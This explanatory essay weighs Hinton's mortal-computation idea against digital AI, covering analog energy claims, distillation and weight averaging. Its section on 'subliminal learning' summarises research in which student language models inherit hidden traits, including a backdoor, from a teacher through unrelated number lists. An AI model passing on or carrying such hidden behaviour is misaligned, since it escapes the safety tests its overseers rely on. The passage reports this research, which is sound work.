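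Momeni and colleagues cite projections by Anderson and others for optical hardware. A light detector adds up all the products in a weighted sum, and its precision depends on the total amount of light it receives. If a precise total takes 1,000 units of light, a sum of 10 products needs 100 units per product, while a sum of 1,000 products needs only 1. The energy per multiplication therefore falls as the sums get longer, whereas in a digital chip it stays the same.

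On this basis, optical hardware could be about 100 times as efficient as the best digital electronics of 2023 for the language models of that time. For models that need 10,000 times as many multiplications per answer, it could be 10,000 to 100,000 times as efficient. The projection includes the energy needed to load the weights from memory, so it assumes the weights are stored as a digital file. Momeni and colleagues caution that memory access and the surrounding electronics can limit the advantage.

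The best-known recent figure for energy savings is a factor of 10,000. It comes from *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the company Extropic and MIT that appeared in *npj Unconventional Computing*, as reported by The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*. The proposed chip is a grid of cells that each produce a random 0 or 1. The neighbouring cells and the trained weights determine how likely a 1 is. After many rounds of updates, the grid settles into a typical pattern. A sequence of up to eight grids gradually turns noise into a picture.

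The researchers estimate the energy for one picture as

E = T · K · L² · E_cell,

where T is the number of grids, K the number of rounds, L the length of a grid's side and E_cell the energy for updating one cell. With 8 grids, 250 rounds, a side of 70 cells and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per update, a picture takes about 20 billionths of a joule. The energy per update includes generating the random bit, setting its probability, the clock and communication between cells.

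The team has built and tested only the circuit that produces random bits. It trained the models in a simulator on GPUs and calculated the other energy use from physical models of circuits. The task was to generate Fashion-MNIST pictures with every pixel reduced to black or white. The researchers estimated the GPU's energy use by dividing the number of operations by the manufacturer's figure for operations per joule. This underestimates the GPU's actual energy use, which favors the GPU in the comparison. But a digital chip designed only for tiny black-and-white pictures would be harder to beat than a general-purpose GPU.

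Jelinčič and colleagues also tried small colour photographs, adding an ordinary neural network to translate between the photographs and the grid's zeros and ones. The combination matched a conventional image generator whose network was about ten times as large. They estimated a total energy saving of roughly tenfold, compared with 10,000-fold on the easier task. The digital part used most of the energy.

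This design doesn't rely on mortality either. The researchers used the chip factory's models of manufacturing variation to check that the random-bit circuit works reliably despite such variation, and they suggest that one piece of hardware could run different sets of weights in turn. In September 2026, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) announced a more than hundredfold gain over GPUs for models similar to those behind language AI, which would run partly on the company's Z1 chip and partly on digital accelerators. Extropic describes the work as an investigation of how Z1 "could potentially be used", so the figure is best treated as another projection, by a company that wants to sell the chip.

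Other claims are supported by even less hardware. Shepherd (2026), in *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, reports that engineers expect a thousandfold gain from an image generator based on oscillators. TechRadar's *Could 'thermodynamic computing' unlock the true possibilities of AI?* attributes the factor of ten billion to proponents of thermodynamic image generation. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) describes how a physical system whose parts fluctuate and influence one another would turn noise into an image by itself, "if realized in analog hardware". Stephen Whitelam of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who has produced simple digits this way, says that nobody yet knows how to design a thermodynamic computer that generates images as well as DALL-E, and that the hardware still has to be worked out.

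### What uncorrected components would add

Estimates of the saving that does require mortality are harder to find in the literature, but the flower-sorting circuit that Jin and Chaffey simulated gives a rough idea of its size. When the circuit learned in situ, it recovered most of its accuracy with transistors about a fifteenth the area of those it needed when it used copied weights. The energy for charging a transistor's input is proportional to the transistor's area, so that energy would also fall about fifteenfold.

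That is close to the best case, because wires and converters wouldn't shrink as much. If charging the transistors' inputs took half of a chip's energy, a fifteenfold reduction in that half would lower the total by 47 per cent. That saving would be worthwhile, but it is far smaller than the factors of 1,000 or more that people associate with analog computing.

Noise limits the saving further. A smaller component has less capacitance, so by the kT/C rule its voltage fluctuates more. Learning can't cancel this noise, so once components are small enough for noise to limit accuracy, accepting more mismatch saves no more energy.

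Leaving out the correction itself doesn't save much energy in operation either. Checking and rewriting memristors, as Wu and colleagues do, uses energy only when the weights change. Skipping this step would hardly benefit a chip that runs for years with the same weights, though it might benefit one that keeps learning. Leaving out circuits that correct the signals continuously would save more, because they draw power all the time.

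A direct test would be to build the same network twice, once from precise components with loaded weights and once from irregular components trained in place, and compare the total energy used at equal accuracy. None of the measurements and projections above makes this comparison, so the energy saved by mortality itself is unknown.

### The brain's 20 watts

The usual argument that such savings are possible is that the human brain runs on only 20 to 30 watts. *Neuromorphic computing* (Dickman, 2025) reports that researchers at Los Alamos and other US Department of Energy laboratories are trying to develop AI that needs only 20 watts. The brain shows that a physical system can be intelligent on very little power, but mortality may not be the reason, since the brain also stores its connection strengths where it uses them and works with noisy, imprecise signals.

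The common comparison between one brain and a whole data centre exaggerates the difference in power use. If a group of servers draws 10 kilowatts and answers 500 people at once, each conversation takes 20 watts, the same as a brain. A 20-watt brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. Training a large digital model takes far more, but the model is trained once for all its copies, whereas each mortal device would have to be trained separately.

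There is also no agreed way to convert what a brain does into digital operations. Very roughly, a brain has 100 trillion synapses, each passing on about one signal per second. At 20 watts, that is 0.2 picojoules per signal, slightly more than the 0.16 picojoules that IBM's chip needs for a multiplication and an addition. A synapse does more than multiply, and the synapse count and signal rate could each be off by a factor of several. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the brain saves energy by using each connection rarely, not by using extraordinarily little energy per operation. A model like GPT-3 uses every weight for every token, but some digital models already leave most of their weights idle at each step.

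### GPT-3 in a toaster

According to the report that Benzon quotes, Hinton told the NeurIPS audience in 2022 that mortal computers would be used for "putting something like GPT-3 in your toaster for one dollar", on a few watts, so that people could talk to their toasters. He said they wouldn't replace digital computers or keep track of anyone's bank balance.

The few watts are the easier part. If the toaster runs on 5 watts and produces ten tokens per second, which is fast enough for conversation, it can use half a joule per token. GPT-3 uses each of its 175 billion weights about once per token, so this allows about 3 picojoules per weight. IBM's chip needed 0.16 picojoules at best. A model with the trillion weights that Hinton mentioned in his 2022 paper would still have 0.5 picojoules per weight, three times what the chip needed.

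These are peak figures for the multiplications alone, and a real system would also need energy to carry signals between chips and perform a language model's other operations. Still, they cast doubt on Hinton's suggestion that mortal computation may be the only way to run a trillion weights on a few watts, because analog chips with loaded weights might also do it.

The one-dollar price is much harder to reach. The speech network used five IBM chips for 45 million weights, or 9 million per chip. At that density, GPT-3 would fill about 19,000 chips. Cheaper fabrication would therefore matter more for the toaster than lower energy use, and mortal hardware might make fabrication cheaper.

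### The cost of making the hardware

A factory that didn't need the precision Hinton considers necessary for digital computers could save money by selling chips it would otherwise reject, or by using a completely different and cheaper process.

Selling chips that would otherwise be rejected would save a limited amount of money. Suppose a silicon wafer costs 10,000 dollars to process and yields 500 chips, half of which fail their tests. Each good chip then costs 40 dollars. If learning could make all 500 usable, each would cost 20 dollars. But makers of digital chips already recover part of this loss by switching off the faulty sections of a chip and selling the rest, so learning would cut the cost per chip by less than half.

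Getting from 20 dollars to something like one dollar for thousands of chips' worth of weights would require a different manufacturing process. Hinton told the NeurIPS audience that one could "grow hardware" without knowing exactly how its parts behave. Nobody has grown a large neural network this way, so there are no costs to compare. Extropic's experience suggests that an unfamiliar process can be a disadvantage. Earlier probabilistic computers got their random bits from magnetic components, which manufacturers have not yet integrated closely with transistors in commercial production. Jelinčič and colleagues at Extropic chose ordinary transistors because existing factories can make them in large numbers. Those factories spread the high cost of developing precise silicon over a huge output, an advantage that a new process would initially lack.

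The size of the hardware also adds to its cost. Momeni and colleagues calculate that an optical model with a quadrillion weights would need light modulators with a total area of about 16 square metres. The manufacturer would also have to pay for the time and equipment to train each mortal device before selling it, whereas a trained digital model can simply be copied onto each chip.

### A moving baseline

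The size of each claimed saving depends on the digital hardware used for comparison, and digital hardware keeps improving. *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on running image generators on analog hardware, cites a compute-in-memory system that was more than 100 times as energy-efficient as an RTX 3090, a 2020 graphics card designed partly for video games. A comparison with newer processors made for AI would be a stricter test.

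If the efficiency of digital chips doubled every two years, an analog design that was ten times as efficient today would lose its lead in less than seven years. A hundredfold lead would last about 13 years. Since a new kind of chip can take many years to reach mass production, a tenfold gain might be gone before the chip went on sale. Digital software also improves, and the tenfold saving from weights with only three values required no analog hardware.

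Momeni and colleagues conclude that analog networks are currently "far from competitive". Because the industry has invested so much in digital systems, they expect commercial success to require efficiency gains of thousands or even millions of times. By that standard, the gain measured on IBM's chip is too small, and a further factor of two or even fifteen from uncorrected components would not determine whether analog networks succeed commercially.

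Ulmann and colleagues are more optimistic about analog computing because they expect digital progress to run into physical limits. Clock speeds have hardly risen in two decades, since doubling a chip's speed more than doubles its power use, and heat and quantum effects make it increasingly hard to pack transistors more densely. Ulmann and several of these colleagues work for anabrid, which makes analog computers, but the limits they describe are real. If digital chips stop improving, a maker of analog chips could take ten years to achieve a tenfold gain without digital chips catching up, and the smaller saving from leaving components uncorrected might become worth pursuing too.

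## Teaching a new device by distillation

A mortal device will eventually fail, and its weights won't work unchanged on a replacement. Hinton proposes distillation, in which a younger analog computer (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an older one (the teacher), though he warns that "education is a slow and painful process".

Distillation is older than the idea of mortal computation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress large digital networks into small ones that needed less computation to run. They thought researchers had been slow to explore the approach because they tended to identify a network's knowledge with its weights. One can instead regard that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a second network can learn with entirely different weights.

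### Softened probabilities

Suppose a teacher network sorts pictures into cars, garbage trucks and carrots. For a picture of a BMW, its last layer produces the scores 4, 2 and 0. A function called softmax turns these into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score of class i and T is a setting called the temperature. At the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.87 for car, 0.12 for garbage truck and 0.02 for carrot. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the wrong answers now have a larger share.

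In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. An ordinary label would contain only the word "car". The teacher's probabilities also show which things the teacher treats as similar, and therefore how it is likely to generalise to pictures it has never seen.

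When the teacher is confident, this information is in very small probabilities. One handwritten 2 might have a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while for another 2 it is the other way round. The ratio shows which digit each 2 resembles more, but probabilities so close to zero hardly affect the student's training. At a temperature of 10, they rise to about 25 and 13 per cent of the right answer's probability, which is large enough for the student to learn from.

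To train the student, the operator feeds the same input to both networks and softens both sets of probabilities at the same temperature. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the loss is

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The slope of this loss with respect to the student's score for class i is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. An untrained student that scores all three classes equally gives each a probability of 0.33. At a temperature of 2, the slopes are then −0.17 for car, 0.04 for garbage truck and 0.12 for carrot. Training raises the score for car, lowers the one for garbage truck a little, and lowers the one for carrot almost three times as much. A plain label would push both wrong scores down equally.

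If the correct labels are known, a second loss can penalise the student for getting them wrong. Hinton and colleagues got the best results when this second loss had a much lower weight than the first. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of distillation on handwritten digits. A large teacher made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller network trained on labels alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the teacher's softened probabilities, it made 74, closing about nine-tenths of the gap.

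### Why the devices needn't match

The loss contains the teacher's outputs but none of its weights. Take the two chips from the copying example, with gains of 1.25 and 0.80 on chip A and the reverse on chip B. Once trained, chip A puts out 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and −1 for the inputs (0, 1). To give the same answers, chip B needs settings that satisfy

0.80 × w₁ = 1 and 1.25 × w₂ = −1,

so w₁ is 1.25 and w₂ is −0.80. These are the settings we calculated earlier from all four gains, but this time nobody had to measure a gain. Chip B only had to adjust its settings until its outputs agreed with chip A's.

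The chips could also differ in their wiring or number of units, as long as they accept the same inputs and their outputs have the same meaning. This makes distillation suitable for the irregular hardware Hinton had in mind. Large differences still make distillation less effective. According to *Knowledge Distillation Circumvents Nonlinearity for Optical Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), it works particularly well when the two networks have nearly the same architecture.

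However, distillation only supplies the target outputs. The student device still needs a learning procedure that works on its own hardware, such as perturbation or physics-aware training, and these have so far worked only on small physical networks. Noise in an analog teacher is a lesser problem because the operator can run the same input several times and average the outputs.

### A hundred bits a sentence

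Hinton calls distillation slow mainly because it carries so little information. In the lecture that Stellar Moments summarises, he describes human teaching as distillation, in which one person produces words and another learns by predicting them. A sentence contains only about 100 bits. Identical digital models can instead average their weight changes, and in an interview quoted by CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits.

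The comparison looks even worse for distillation if we count every bit of the weights. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits. At 100 bits a sentence, that equals 160 billion sentences, or about 5,000 years of teaching at one sentence per second.

Reading 160 billion sentences is more feasible for a machine than for a person. At 20 words each, that is 3.2 trillion words, and developers already train language models on trillions of tokens. So even if the student had to receive every bit, educating a new device would take roughly as much text as training a large model from scratch. That would be a lot of training for each replacement device, but the industry already does as much for each new model.

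The student needs far fewer than 16 trillion bits, though. Researchers can measure how much a model stores by training it on random data, which contain no pattern, so the model can predict them only by memorising them. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight in GPT-family models. A similar test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per weight for another family. For a trillion weights, these figures reduce the 160 billion sentences to 36 billion and 8 billion. Both figures are rough, since they differ more than fourfold and come from models with far fewer than a trillion weights.

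Some of the bits a model stores are useless to the student. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, moves many weights but doesn't change the outputs, so the student doesn't need to learn the units' order. Weights bound to a device also encode its faults, which a student on another chip is better off not learning.

Two machines can also exchange much more than words. Hinton's figure is a hundred bits per sentence, but a teacher with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can supply a probability for each of them at every position. At 16 bits per probability, that is 800,000 bits per token, which comes to 16 million for a sentence of 20 tokens, or 16 trillion for a million sentences. This raw count also exaggerates, because a language model calculates all 50,000 probabilities from a much smaller set of numbers in its last layer, and the student can already predict many of those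 probabilities. But if 16 bits per weight is a fair measure of what copies share, counting the same way makes distillation 160,000 times faster than Hinton's figure suggests.

The 100-bit figure gives good reason to think people learn slowly from one another, but it's a poor estimate of how long one device would take to teach another. Sharing weights, where possible, is still much faster than distillation.

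A more practical limit is the teacher's time. A mortal teacher runs on only one device, which has to process the whole transfer set (the inputs used for distillation), whereas a digital teacher can run on thousands of processors at once. Processing 500 billion tokens would take about 1,600 years at ten tokens per second, the pace assumed for Hinton's toaster, and about six days at a million tokens per second.

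The teacher has to do this only once, because the operator can record its answers. If the recording keeps the ten most likely tokens at each position, with 16 bits for each token's identity and 16 for its probability, 500 billion positions take up about 20 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The operator could use the file to train any number of new devices after the old one had failed. Owners of mortal hardware could therefore make such a recording in advance as a backup, although it would preserve only what the teacher's answers to those inputs reveal.

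### How good the student becomes

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled study of distillation in language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained digital teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured how well each model predicted the next token of real text. They used the results to derive a formula that predicts a student's performance to within about 1 per cent.

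According to the formula, the teacher's size and training affect the student only through how well the teacher predicts text. A larger student, or one that trains on more tokens, comes closer to its teacher, and in some runs the student outperformed its teacher.

Beyond a certain point, stronger teachers produced worse students, an effect known as the capacity gap. As teachers got stronger, their students' probabilities differed more from theirs, until the students could no longer benefit from the teachers' improvement. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a difference between teacher and student in the ability to learn, which depends only partly on size. A capacity gap could therefore exist even between two chips of identical design, if one has learned for years and the other has a week to catch up.

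They also compared distillation with ordinary training on text. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only while the number of tokens or amount of computing used to train the student stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data, ordinary training did at least as well. Distillation also takes more computing per token, because the teacher has to process the text too. By their formula, a teacher the same size as the student adds a third to the computing.

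When a mortal device wears out and needs replacing, the teacher already exists. But if the owner kept the original training data, the new device could learn from those instead. Distillation matters most when the data are gone or when the old device learned from experiences that nobody recorded.

### A good student is not a copy

A student can perform as well as its teacher and still give different answers. If both get 90 per cent of a test right but miss different questions, they disagree on 20 per cent of it. Fidelity, the degree to which their answers agree, is usually far from perfect.

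*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) tested some students with the same architecture as their teachers. These students could in principle have matched their teachers perfectly, but their predictions often differed greatly from the teachers'. In one test on small photographs sorted into 100 classes, adding artificial pictures to the transfer set increased the agreement but made the student less accurate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement on the most likely class stayed below 100 per cent whenever student and teacher had the same architecture, although students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation.

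*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation improved student language models, but that how closely a student agreed with its teacher had little to do with how well it performed.

An owner who only wants a working replacement can accept this. It is more of a problem for anyone who has tested the old device for safety. The new one may behave differently in the cases those tests covered, so each student would need its own tests.

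### What the transfer set leaves out

A student is most likely to miss rare cases, since few of them appear in the transfer set. In an extreme test of this in the 2015 paper, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set, so the student never saw one. It made 206 errors on the test, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of these errors occurred because the student had learned that 3 was hardly ever the answer. When the researchers raised one number, the bias added to the score for 3, the student made only 109 errors and recognised 98.6 per cent of the threes.

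The student learned about threes from the teacher's small probabilities, which showed how much each of the other digits resembled a 3. When the transfer set contained only sevens and eights, the student misclassified 47.3 per cent of all test digits, and a similar correction reduced this to 13.2 per cent.

These results are impressive, but digits are a favourable case because their shapes overlap. A student can't work out one person's date of birth from the teacher's answers about other people, so that fact is lost if the transfer set has no question about it. The researchers also chose the corrections that gave the best results on the test set, which contained the missing digits. The owner of a dead device might not be able to do the same, because they might not know what was missing.

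### Lists of numbers that teach a love of cats

A student sometimes picks up a trait that has no apparent connection with the transfer set. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter instructs a teacher model to love cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers. The student starts as the same model without the instruction and trains on the remaining answers, typically 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, it may answer "cat" far more often than it did before training.

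The original experiments found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights. A short calculation shows why a shared start could matter. Let the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and let the teacher's training shift its weights by Δ. For any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J contains the slope of each output with respect to each weight. A small step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. To see whether the step points towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

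Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the student's weights never move away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. Training the student to match the teacher on lists of numbers can therefore also make its responses about cats more like the teacher's. This argument fails if the student starts from other weights, because the difference between the models is then no longer Δ.

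Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. They trained thousands of small language models from the Pythia and OLMo families on number lists from teachers that favoured a particular animal. Control students trained on lists from teachers with no such preference. The table shows how many students came to favour the animal more than every control did, and how much the probability of naming it typically rose in those students.

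| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect still occurs when the teacher and student don't share a starting point, but it is usually much weaker. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) suggest that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns a similar shift from the numbers. Different models represent cats by different directions, so a shift that works in one model has little effect in another.

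Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found it usually absent when all weights were trained, though Tang and colleagues produced it that way in one small model. Subliminal learning can transfer more than a fondness for animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), it passed on a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) and a better ability to count letters.

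In the transfers described so far, the student received only the numbers the teacher had written. A student that receives the teacher's full probabilities, as in Hinton's form of distillation, gets much more direct evidence of the teacher's preferences. A teacher with a preference for bears gives words like "bear" a slightly higher probability, even in a text about something else. When Tang and colleagues used full probabilities, this preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and among the small Pythia models, sharing a starting point with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, the transfer dropped sharply once they excluded animal names from the comparison.

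Two papers disagree about what the teacher and student must have in common. Both study a simpler version of the effect, in which a network has extra outputs besides the ten for handwritten digits. The student learns only to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it becomes able to recognise digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the student must start with the same weights as the teacher. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the student only needs a compatible output layer. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because networks with the same starting weights also start with the same output layer.

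If every analog chip learns from its own random starting weights, these experiments suggest that few hidden traits would pass between chips through unrelated data. That would protect the student from some of the teacher's faults, but nothing useful would come across by accident either, so the transfer set would have to cover everything worth keeping. If engineers first load the same software-trained weights into every chip, the chips start out the same except for their mismatch. Their slopes J would differ slightly, so the calculation above would hold only approximately, and some of the student's training would go into correcting differences between the chips that are unrelated to what the teacher learned. Hidden traits might still get through, but nobody has tested this on hardware.

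If a new device learns from the old one's full probabilities, it will probably pick up the old device's biases and mistakes along with its skills, even from texts that never mention them. Different hardware would probably offer little protection against this.

### From one physical device to another

No published experiment appears to have taught one analog device from scratch using only the final outputs of another. The closest work mostly uses a digital teacher. For example, *Noisy Machines* (2020) distills a clean network into a copy with random errors added during training, so that the copy will tolerate the noise of analog hardware. The paper treats noise as reducing a network's capacity to learn. If that is right, an analog student would have less capacity than a precise digital teacher of the same size.

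Teachers that run on dedicated chips are common. In *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, Lyu (2026) discusses teachers on field-programmable gate arrays, the kind of chip on which Thompson evolved his circuit. Lyu notes that a student can reproduce these teachers' function without access to their weights or architecture, which also lets outsiders distil a model without the owner's consent. But such chips normally compute digitally, so the teachers' weights aren't tied to one device.

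Afroz and colleagues came closest to Hinton's scheme when they trained neurons on one analog chip to reproduce the recorded outputs of the corresponding neurons on another. This is distillation between physical devices, but they also used transferred weights, calibration and signals from inside the first chip, which is more help than Hinton's scheme allows.

Their result does support a conjecture by the gears to ascension, who expected that roughly copying a chip's contents and then distilling would work better than distilling alone. The second chip learned much faster starting from a rough copy than from scratch. Anyone who can still read the old device's weights therefore has good reason to load them into the new one before distillation starts, even if they don't work there yet.

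## Does sharing knowledge outweigh saving energy?

Hinton spent his last couple of years at Google trying to run large language models on analog hardware that would use about 30 watts instead of a megawatt. He says in a podcast interview, Sana's *Rethinking AI’s power and limits*, that he never made it work but that the attempt taught him to appreciate digital computation.

In the abstract of his MIT lecture, Hinton argues that thousands of identical digital models can study different data and average their weight changes, so that each benefits from all the data. Mortal devices can only teach one another slowly. Digital computers can also use backpropagation, which scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological computation. It uses more energy, but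 is preferable if that energy is available, according to notes on Hinton's June 2025 Toronto talk by audience member justunsix in *Frontiers of AI*.

The premise about backpropagation is well supported, but it concerns only how a model learns, not how it runs afterwards. An owner can train a model digitally and then run it on an analog chip.

Hinton's estimates of the digital advantage range from thousands to billions because they measure different things. He says chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. The larger figures are for how much more efficiently machines share information than people do, which is millions of times in the University of Bristol abstract and billions in the lecture that Stellar Moments summarises.

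The smaller figure is more relevant to learning, but it is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 146 million words, while developers train language models on trillions. So a chatbot that holds thousands of times more knowledge than a person was also trained on tens of thousands of times more words. The comparison is rough, because people also learn from sight and touch. The digital advantage seems to come from how much training data a model can process, and using more copies doesn't reduce the energy needed to process it. At best, a thousand copies use a thousand times the power of one and finish in a thousandth of the time.

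### How copies merge what they learn

In data-parallel training, every machine starts with the same weights and receives a different batch of data. Each uses backpropagation to calculate the slope of the error for every weight. The machines then average their slopes and all make the same update:

w_new = w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K,

where g₁ to g_K are the slopes from K machines and η is the step size. Suppose a weight is 0.500 and the data on four machines call for changes of +0.010, −0.004, +0.006 and 0. The average is +0.003, so the weight becomes 0.503 on all four.

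If the batches are equally large, the result is the same as if one machine had processed all the data together, apart from rounding. Because the copies merge after every step, they always hold the same knowledge and in effect act as one model that processes data very fast.

Merging after every step requires fast connections between the machines. *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) describes the alternative, in which all machines begin a round with identical weights, make several updates on their own data and then merge. The best-known version for language models is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which lets the copies learn separately for hundreds of steps. This is close to the process Hinton describes to Sana, where copies start with the same weights, do a tiny bit of learning and share again.

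Merging less often works, with a modest loss. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares merging intervals for one language model. On two machines, perplexity was 34.1 when they merged after every step, 35.4 when they merged every 128 steps, and 36.4 when they merged every 512. On four machines, the figures were 34.1, 33.3 and 36.0. Waiting 512 steps instead of 128 cut the data exchanged between two machines from 94 to 24 gigabytes. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo has matched ordinary data-parallel training with up to eight copies, far fewer than the 10,000 in Hinton's lectures.

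Plain averaging also dilutes what each copy learns. Hinton illustrates weight sharing with a thousand students who each take one course and end up knowing all thousand courses. Suppose they averaged their weights only once, at the end, and only the chemistry course affected a certain weight. If that course changed the weight by 1, the average change would be 0.001. The students would have to merge often and keep studying. DiLoCo treats the average change as a direction to move in, and continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), this gives much better models than simple weight averaging.

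Copies of a network that learn separately for too long may become impossible to average. One copy might use its first unit for cats and its second for dogs, while another does the reverse. Both work, but averaging their weights produces units that each respond half to cats and half to dogs. Starting every round from the same weights keeps the units' roles aligned.

### Copies in service

Developers do nearly all of a chatbot's training before they release a new version, and the weights then stay fixed while the model answers questions. If a chatbot seems to remember an earlier conversation, its software has saved the text and added it to the new prompt. Yet Hinton sometimes talks as if copies also shared what they learn in daily use. The physicist writing in OhmyNews quotes him comparing them to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them has learned, and objects that listeners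 will imagine chatbots learning from their users and passing the lessons on at once.

This correction is fair. Weight sharing helps explain how a model came to know so much before its release. But what a user tells one copy doesn't change any other copy's weights unless the developer collects the conversation and trains on it.

The physicist also doubts that such sharing could work. Data on one server might lower a weight that data on another would raise. Users also joke, make mistakes and lie. Updating every copy would take enormous computing and network capacity.

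Conflicting changes are the least serious of these problems. Training examples constantly push the same weight in different directions, as in the four-machine example, and averaging resolves the conflict. Merging can also be done without a data centre. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes federated learning, the method DiLoCo grew out of. A server sends a model to many consumer devices, each device trains it a little on its own data, and the server takes a weighted average of the changes. Bad data is a more serious obstacle, because averaging doesn't separate true claims from false ones. If 900 of 1,000 copies learn the same false rumour, the merged model will probably learn it too. A developer who trains centrally can at least filter the conversations first.

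The physicist's other objection, that digital runs often differ in their last bits, matters little for merging. The copies in DiLoCo differ by far more than rounding errors after hundreds of separate updates, and merging them still produces a good model. Each merge also gives every copy the same new weights, which removes any rounding differences between them.

### Averaging across analog chips

If copies needn't be identical, analog chips might be able to share some of what they learn. Take the two chips from the copying example. Chip A has gains of 1.25 and 0.80 and works with settings of 0.80 and −1.25. Chip B has the reverse gains and works with 1.25 and −0.80. Averaging the settings gives 1.025 and −1.025, which suit neither chip. For the inputs 0.8 and 1, chip A should put out −0.2, but with the averaged settings it puts out

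(1.25 × 1.025 × 0.8) + (0.80 × −1.025 × 1) = 1.025 − 0.82 = +0.205.

Chip B makes the same mistake when the inputs are the other way round.

Averaging the changes works better. Suppose new data require the first effective weight on both chips to rise from 1 to 1.1. Chip A's setting must rise by 0.08 and chip B's by 0.125, so the average change is 0.1025. Applying this average to both chips raises the effective weight by 0.128 on chip A and 0.082 on chip B. Both increases are roughly the required 0.1, and each chip can learn to correct the remaining error by itself.

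So the line between hardware that can share weights and hardware that can't may be less sharp than Hinton's argument implies. But this calculation leaves out offsets, noise and interactions between components, and it wouldn't apply to the irregular wiring Hinton had in mind.

Mortal devices can also pool their experience without merging weights. A robot can send its camera recordings to a data centre, and other devices can learn from them. People can't share experience that way, so the human brain is a poor guide to how fast mortal devices could learn from one another.

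### When is a device worth teaching?

Sharing saves energy as well as time, because a developer trains a digital model once for all its copies. Suppose N devices each run for a time t. A digital model takes energy D to train, and each device draws power P_d. A mortal device takes energy M to teach and draws power P_m. The mortal devices use less energy in total if

M < (P_d − P_m)t + D/N.

If only one device is needed, making it mortal avoids all the energy used in digital training. A training run of 10 million kilowatt-hours adds only 10 kilowatt-hours per device when a million devices share the result. When a manufacturer makes many devices, mortality therefore saves energy only if teaching one device uses less energy than the device saves in its lifetime.

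The figures in this example are invented. If a mortal device draws 1 watt where a digital one draws 100, five years of continuous use save 99 watts × 43,800 hours, or about 4,336 kilowatt-hours. If it draws 0.01 watts where a digital one draws 1, the saving is about 43 kilowatt-hours. Both mortal devices cut power a hundredfold, but teaching the smaller one can use only a hundredth as much energy before it cancels the saving.

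Suppose teaching a device takes 30 days on equipment that draws 500 watts, which comes to 360 kilowatt-hours.

| Invented case | Saved in use (kWh) | Left after teaching (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 W to 1 W, continuous use for five years | 4,336 | 3,976 |
| The same, with random early failures | 2,741 | 2,381 |
| The same, without failures but used one hour a day | 181 | −179 |
| 1 W to 0.01 W, continuous use for five years | 43 | −317 |

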